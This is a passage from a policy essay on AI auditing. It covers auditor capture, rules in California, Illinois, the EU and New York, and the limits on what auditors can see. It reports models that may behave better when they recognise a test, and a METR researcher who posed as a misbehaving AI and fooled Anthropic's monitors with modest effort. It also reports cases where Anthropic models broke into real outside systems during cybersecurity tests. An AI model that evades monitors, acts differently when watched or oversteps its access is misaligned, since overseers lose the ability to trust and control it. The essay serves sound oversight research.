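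The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were the main cause of the false reports, and not just a few dishonest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest audit.

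The experiment can't show which change caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group got everything except the bonus. The changes also support each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and plants could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

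The case for the package as a whole is strong. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the results might weaken over time if the back-checkers began colluding with auditors. The biggest difference for AI is that many findings about a developer's risk management are matters of judgement, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney again within days.

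### What the AI laws change

Under SB 813, California's state-approved auditors (IVOs) can charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't change q or V, because a developer can still pay this year's auditor in full and hire a more agreeable one next year.

The law does increase L. The grounds for suspending or removing an IVO must cover misrepresentations in audit reports and conflicts of interest, so an IVO that hides a problem could lose its official status. The importance of that loss will depend on demand for IVOs, because nobody has to hire one. The law doesn't provide for back-checks, so p may stay low unless an accident or a lawsuit draws attention to an old audit.

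According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois auditors must have appropriate expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The conflict rules exclude auditors with some extra reasons to please a developer, but auditors still have an incentive to please the developer because it hires them each year. However, a developer that dislikes its audit can't stop being audited, and if few firms are qualified, it may struggle to replace its auditor, which would lower q.

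Illinois may also raise p a little. DLA Piper notes that developers must keep the unredacted version of each report while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. If something goes wrong, investigators may be able to compare the audit with what happened. But Illinois auditors have no state designation to lose, so L will depend more on their reputation and any lawsuits. V could be very large, since the law covers only a few rich companies and an auditor may depend heavily on one of them.

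The EU's rules for notified bodies go further on independence. According to Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their staff can't help design or market the system, and the bodies can't do consultancy that might compromise their judgement. This reduces V, because a notified body can't hope to win a consulting contract from a company it has just certified. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, requires auditors to be independent but not licensed, so they have no official credential to lose.

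### Documented and predicted capture in AI

The clearest evidence of compromised independence in AI comes from voluntary audits of hiring software. Raji and colleagues describe two cases. Pymetrics, which sold such software, had a "cooperative audit" in which it helped decide what the auditors would ask. HireVue, another vendor, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and publicized it through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

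In these cases, companies influenced what auditors examined and what the public learned. The cases don't show that the auditors knowingly reported anything false, as many auditors in Gujarat apparently did. A company can also exploit an audit method without capturing anyone. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be 100% accurate under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, but the main complaint against it was about how it had collected people's photographs.

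Capture in the new compulsory systems is still a prediction, because neither the Illinois audits nor the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have taken effect. It is a reasonable one, because the payment arrangements resemble those that failed in credit ratings and pollution audits. Langenbucher expects the danger to vary by firm. A new AI audit firm has little reputation to protect, so it may rationally attract customers with overly positive certificates. An established accounting firm has more reputation to lose, but it may also want to sell consulting to the companies it audits.

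### Remedies and their costs

Raji and colleagues conclude that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. They suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay for the audit. They also propose an audit oversight board to set standards, monitor auditors and discipline those who break the rules.

Their precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits. One study in their review found that auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than auditors it wasn't allowed to inspect. This supports inspection and discipline, which raise p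 and L, but it isn't evidence for assignment, because US public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Assignment would reduce q much more, but auditors would then depend on whoever assigns them. A board that assigns the contracts may prefer firms that don't embarrass it. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms limits this favouritism, but it needs a long enough list and may select an auditor who knows little about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than one year where a client takes a long time to understand.

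Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period, limits V. Familiarity seems to make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits found that auditors were easier on suppliers they had inspected before. But auditors also get better at their job as they learn how a company works, and the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits, apart from some signs that a new lead partner spotted old mistakes. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports, but a plant could still choose another lenient firm afterwards.

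Bans on selling other services have somewhat better support. Raji and colleagues cite research that found lower-quality financial audits where clients were willing to buy other services later, and more improper passes at emissions-testing stations that could sell more to their customers. Another study found no effect on the quality of independent experts' reports on company takeovers, so the danger may depend on the type of work. In a young field like AI, a ban could also exclude some of the people best able to audit a system, because they may earn their living by advising the companies that build them.

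The remaining option is to raise L by making auditors pay for the harm they fail to prevent. Courts have disagreed about when auditors should be liable. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, made breast implants with industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had certified that the company complied with EU rules. Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on the manufacturer's documents, but French courts found it negligent. The EU later required such certifiers, known as notified bodies, to make unannounced visits, which gives courts a clearer duty to judge them by.

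Strict liability would make an auditor pay even if it had been careful. Langenbucher rejects this for AI because the standards are vague and still changing, and auditors often see only part of a system. Insurance would be expensive, and nervous auditors might demand precautions that aren't worth their cost. Langenbucher prefers accreditation, independence rules and the publication of testing methods, which would let other experts spot weak audits and so raise p. The objections to strict liability are persuasive against making auditors pay for every harm that a certified system causes. They are much weaker when an auditor has invented its results, since a court can establish that a test never took place without a settled definition of fairness.

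## Whether auditors can do the job

In their 2017 article, Abbott and colleagues attribute the failures of intermediaries mainly to capture and write much less about honest auditors who can't do the work. They assume that intermediaries bring expertise and operational capacity, and leave accreditation to confirm this. That assumption is fair for a food inspector testing for salmonella, but doubtful in AI, where there is no agreed method for showing that a frontier model is safe and the developer usually knows far more than anyone it hires.

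Remedies for capture do little when auditors can't find the problems. An auditor that misses a problem will honestly report that there is none, regardless of who pays it.

### What an auditor can see

The simplest kind of access lets an auditor send a model questions or tasks and study the answers. One success proves that the model can do something dangerous, but a failure proves much less, because the auditor may have set the wrong tasks.

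Tasks can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

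Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) warned that such awareness may have made the results of the alignment tests less reliable. These tests look for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

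An auditor with access to the model's internals can train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, or look for internal activity that suggests the model has detected that it is being tested. An auditor with access to the training data can check whether it contains the test questions. Auditors can't yet determine a model's goals directly from this technical information, but they can use it to settle some questions that querying the model can't.

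METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of them could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing the steps down. This was an important reason METR concluded that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. Another piece of evidence was weaker because METR had to rely on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

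Other questions are about the company, such as whether its monitoring catches misbehavior. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An auditor who had only Anthropic's description of its monitors would have struggled to learn either fact.

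Even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An auditor given only the first results would have had little reason to suspect that a case was missing.

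### Levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences.

AAL-1 roughly matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

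Auditors at the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would assume still less. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so every audit of a frontier developer still depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

Audit findings may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. METR has similarly concluded from experience that periodic assessments of a whole company are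 much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual review of one model at its public release. Yearly audits like those in Illinois fit governance fairly well, but a model could be replaced several times between audits.

The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor investigated and how much it had to take on trust, not how safe the company's models are, so a thorough AAL-2 audit might well conclude that the models are dangerous. Several of the proposal's many authors also have an interest in the field's growth, because they work for organisations that evaluate or certify technology, including METR.

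### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is funded by donors, so its work for Anthropic helps separate the question of competence from the problem of fees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In support, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist.

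In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made some minor changes but kept all their conclusions.

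Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

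They had also seen some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone equally skilled who read only the public report would have formed a more favourable view, so access mattered here as well as expertise.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November the team published two results of a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. It also thought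 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning behind the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material, which is considerably better than a silent redaction. Still, deeper access had moved part of the problem from the auditor to readers, who had to trust METR's judgement because they couldn't see that evidence.

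### Following a framework and judging it

An auditor can ask whether a company follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework makes its systems safe. Illinois requires an answer to the first question. An auditor can answer much of it with ordinary skills, by checking dates and signatures, interviewing staff and comparing the framework's procedures with what people did. Medzini's argument that intermediaries' routines make assurance more effective seems strongest for this kind of work.

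Judging the framework requires someone who can find flaws in a technical argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by greatly accelerating AI research before fully automating it.

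METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report. A compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong and recorded that Anthropic had done a survey and published a risk report.

The two questions can't always be separated. Whether a model has crossed a company's warning threshold is formally a question about compliance, but METR needed extensive private data and much judgement to conclude even that it was plausible. The company can also revise the threshold, and an auditor checking compliance has to apply whichever version is in force. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among its policy changes.

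Few organisations have all the skills needed for AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations without the full range form consortia. Anthropic already divides the work to some extent among METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The British government's roadmap lists a lack of skills and limited access to information among the main obstacles for assurance firms. These firms need people who understand law, ethics and standards as well as machine learning, and their clients may be reluctant to hand over confidential information.

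Many people with the right technical experience got it at AI developers, which creates a conflict between expertise and independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. Like a ban on consulting, cooling-off periods would shrink the pool of qualified auditors in the short run.

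### Is it too early to designate auditors?

Software companies objected to California's SB 813, arguing that it was premature to designate IVOs when there were no settled standards for AI audits. A state will struggle to identify competent auditors if it can't define a good audit.

The reply is that designation can help create the standards. The state agency must write criteria, so it will have to learn how auditors work and decide which methods to accept. It can then use the IVOs' annual reports to compare methods. Auditors will also learn which criteria they can check, as fishery certifiers did.

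Waiting for standards also has drawbacks, as the delays under the EU's AI Act have shown, but official recognition may be hard to withdraw later, as it was with credit ratings. California's law seems a sensible compromise, because using an IVO is voluntary and a poor first set of criteria would do limited damage. The objection is much stronger against the federal discussion draft, which would require large developers to use IVOs before anyone knew whether the designation meant much.

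### What happened in New York

Auditors' reports are of little use to a regulator that can't tell good reports from bad ones. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best available test of this in AI. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

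The audit itself is quite simple. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. New York's law doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks good employees, or whether it disadvantages older or disabled people. Auditors in New York therefore had a definite calculation that any competent statistician can do, while auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent.

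The law still produced few audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These counts don't show how many of the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that weighs the score equally with other factors may not need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

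Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the study suggests that employers' discretion could also explain the result, since a company with a low ratio has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

A later audit of the regulator found problems unrelated to the law's wording. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

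The department relied on complaints, the "fire alarm" approach to monitoring, but it was unlikely to receive many. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Few employers had posted notices, and candidates can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

A shortage of expertise is only part of the explanation. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had violated the law. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems in the same documents, so the work was evidently possible. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A redacted report on catastrophic risk from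 an Illinois developer will be much harder for a state agency to judge.

### Accreditation without an agreed test

An accreditor today can check whether an AI auditor's staff have relevant qualifications, whether the firm follows its written procedures and whether it has rules against conflicts of interest. It can also watch an audit. These checks would weed out careless and conflicted firms, but a firm could pass them all and still be unable to recognise a dangerous model.

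In more mature fields, accreditors can test laboratories directly by sending them the same sample, whose composition is known, and checking their answers. Frontier AI has no such sample, because nobody knows the right answer for a real model. Accreditors could instead give each applicant a model with a deliberately planted fault and ask them to find it. Researchers already train models like this to study misalignment. The test would measure whether an auditor can find a known fault, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the results would reveal little about the auditor's ability to judge a company's governance.

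Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements, so that a firm qualified in cybersecurity wouldn't automatically count as qualified in other areas. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, to supervise the programme. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors and developers, and without them it would mostly inspect paperwork.

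A weak accreditor does more harm when companies choose their own auditors. In a hypothetical market of ten audit firms, five are competent and find a serious fault 80% of the time, while the other five find it 20% of the time. If the accreditor rejects four of the weak firms but lets one through, an auditor picked at random from the remaining six will find the fault 70% of the time, up from 50% for the original ten. But a developer that wants a lenient audit can hire the one weak firm, which still has only a 20% chance of finding the fault. Because that firm is now accredited, customers also have less reason to doubt its report.

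The EU's stopgap for the AI Act carries some of this risk because it lets certain notified bodies assess AI based on an earlier approval to assess products such as medical devices or lifts. Some of these bodies will have learned a lot about AI through that work, but others may not have. A manufacturer looking at the official list would have trouble telling which bodies have that knowledge.
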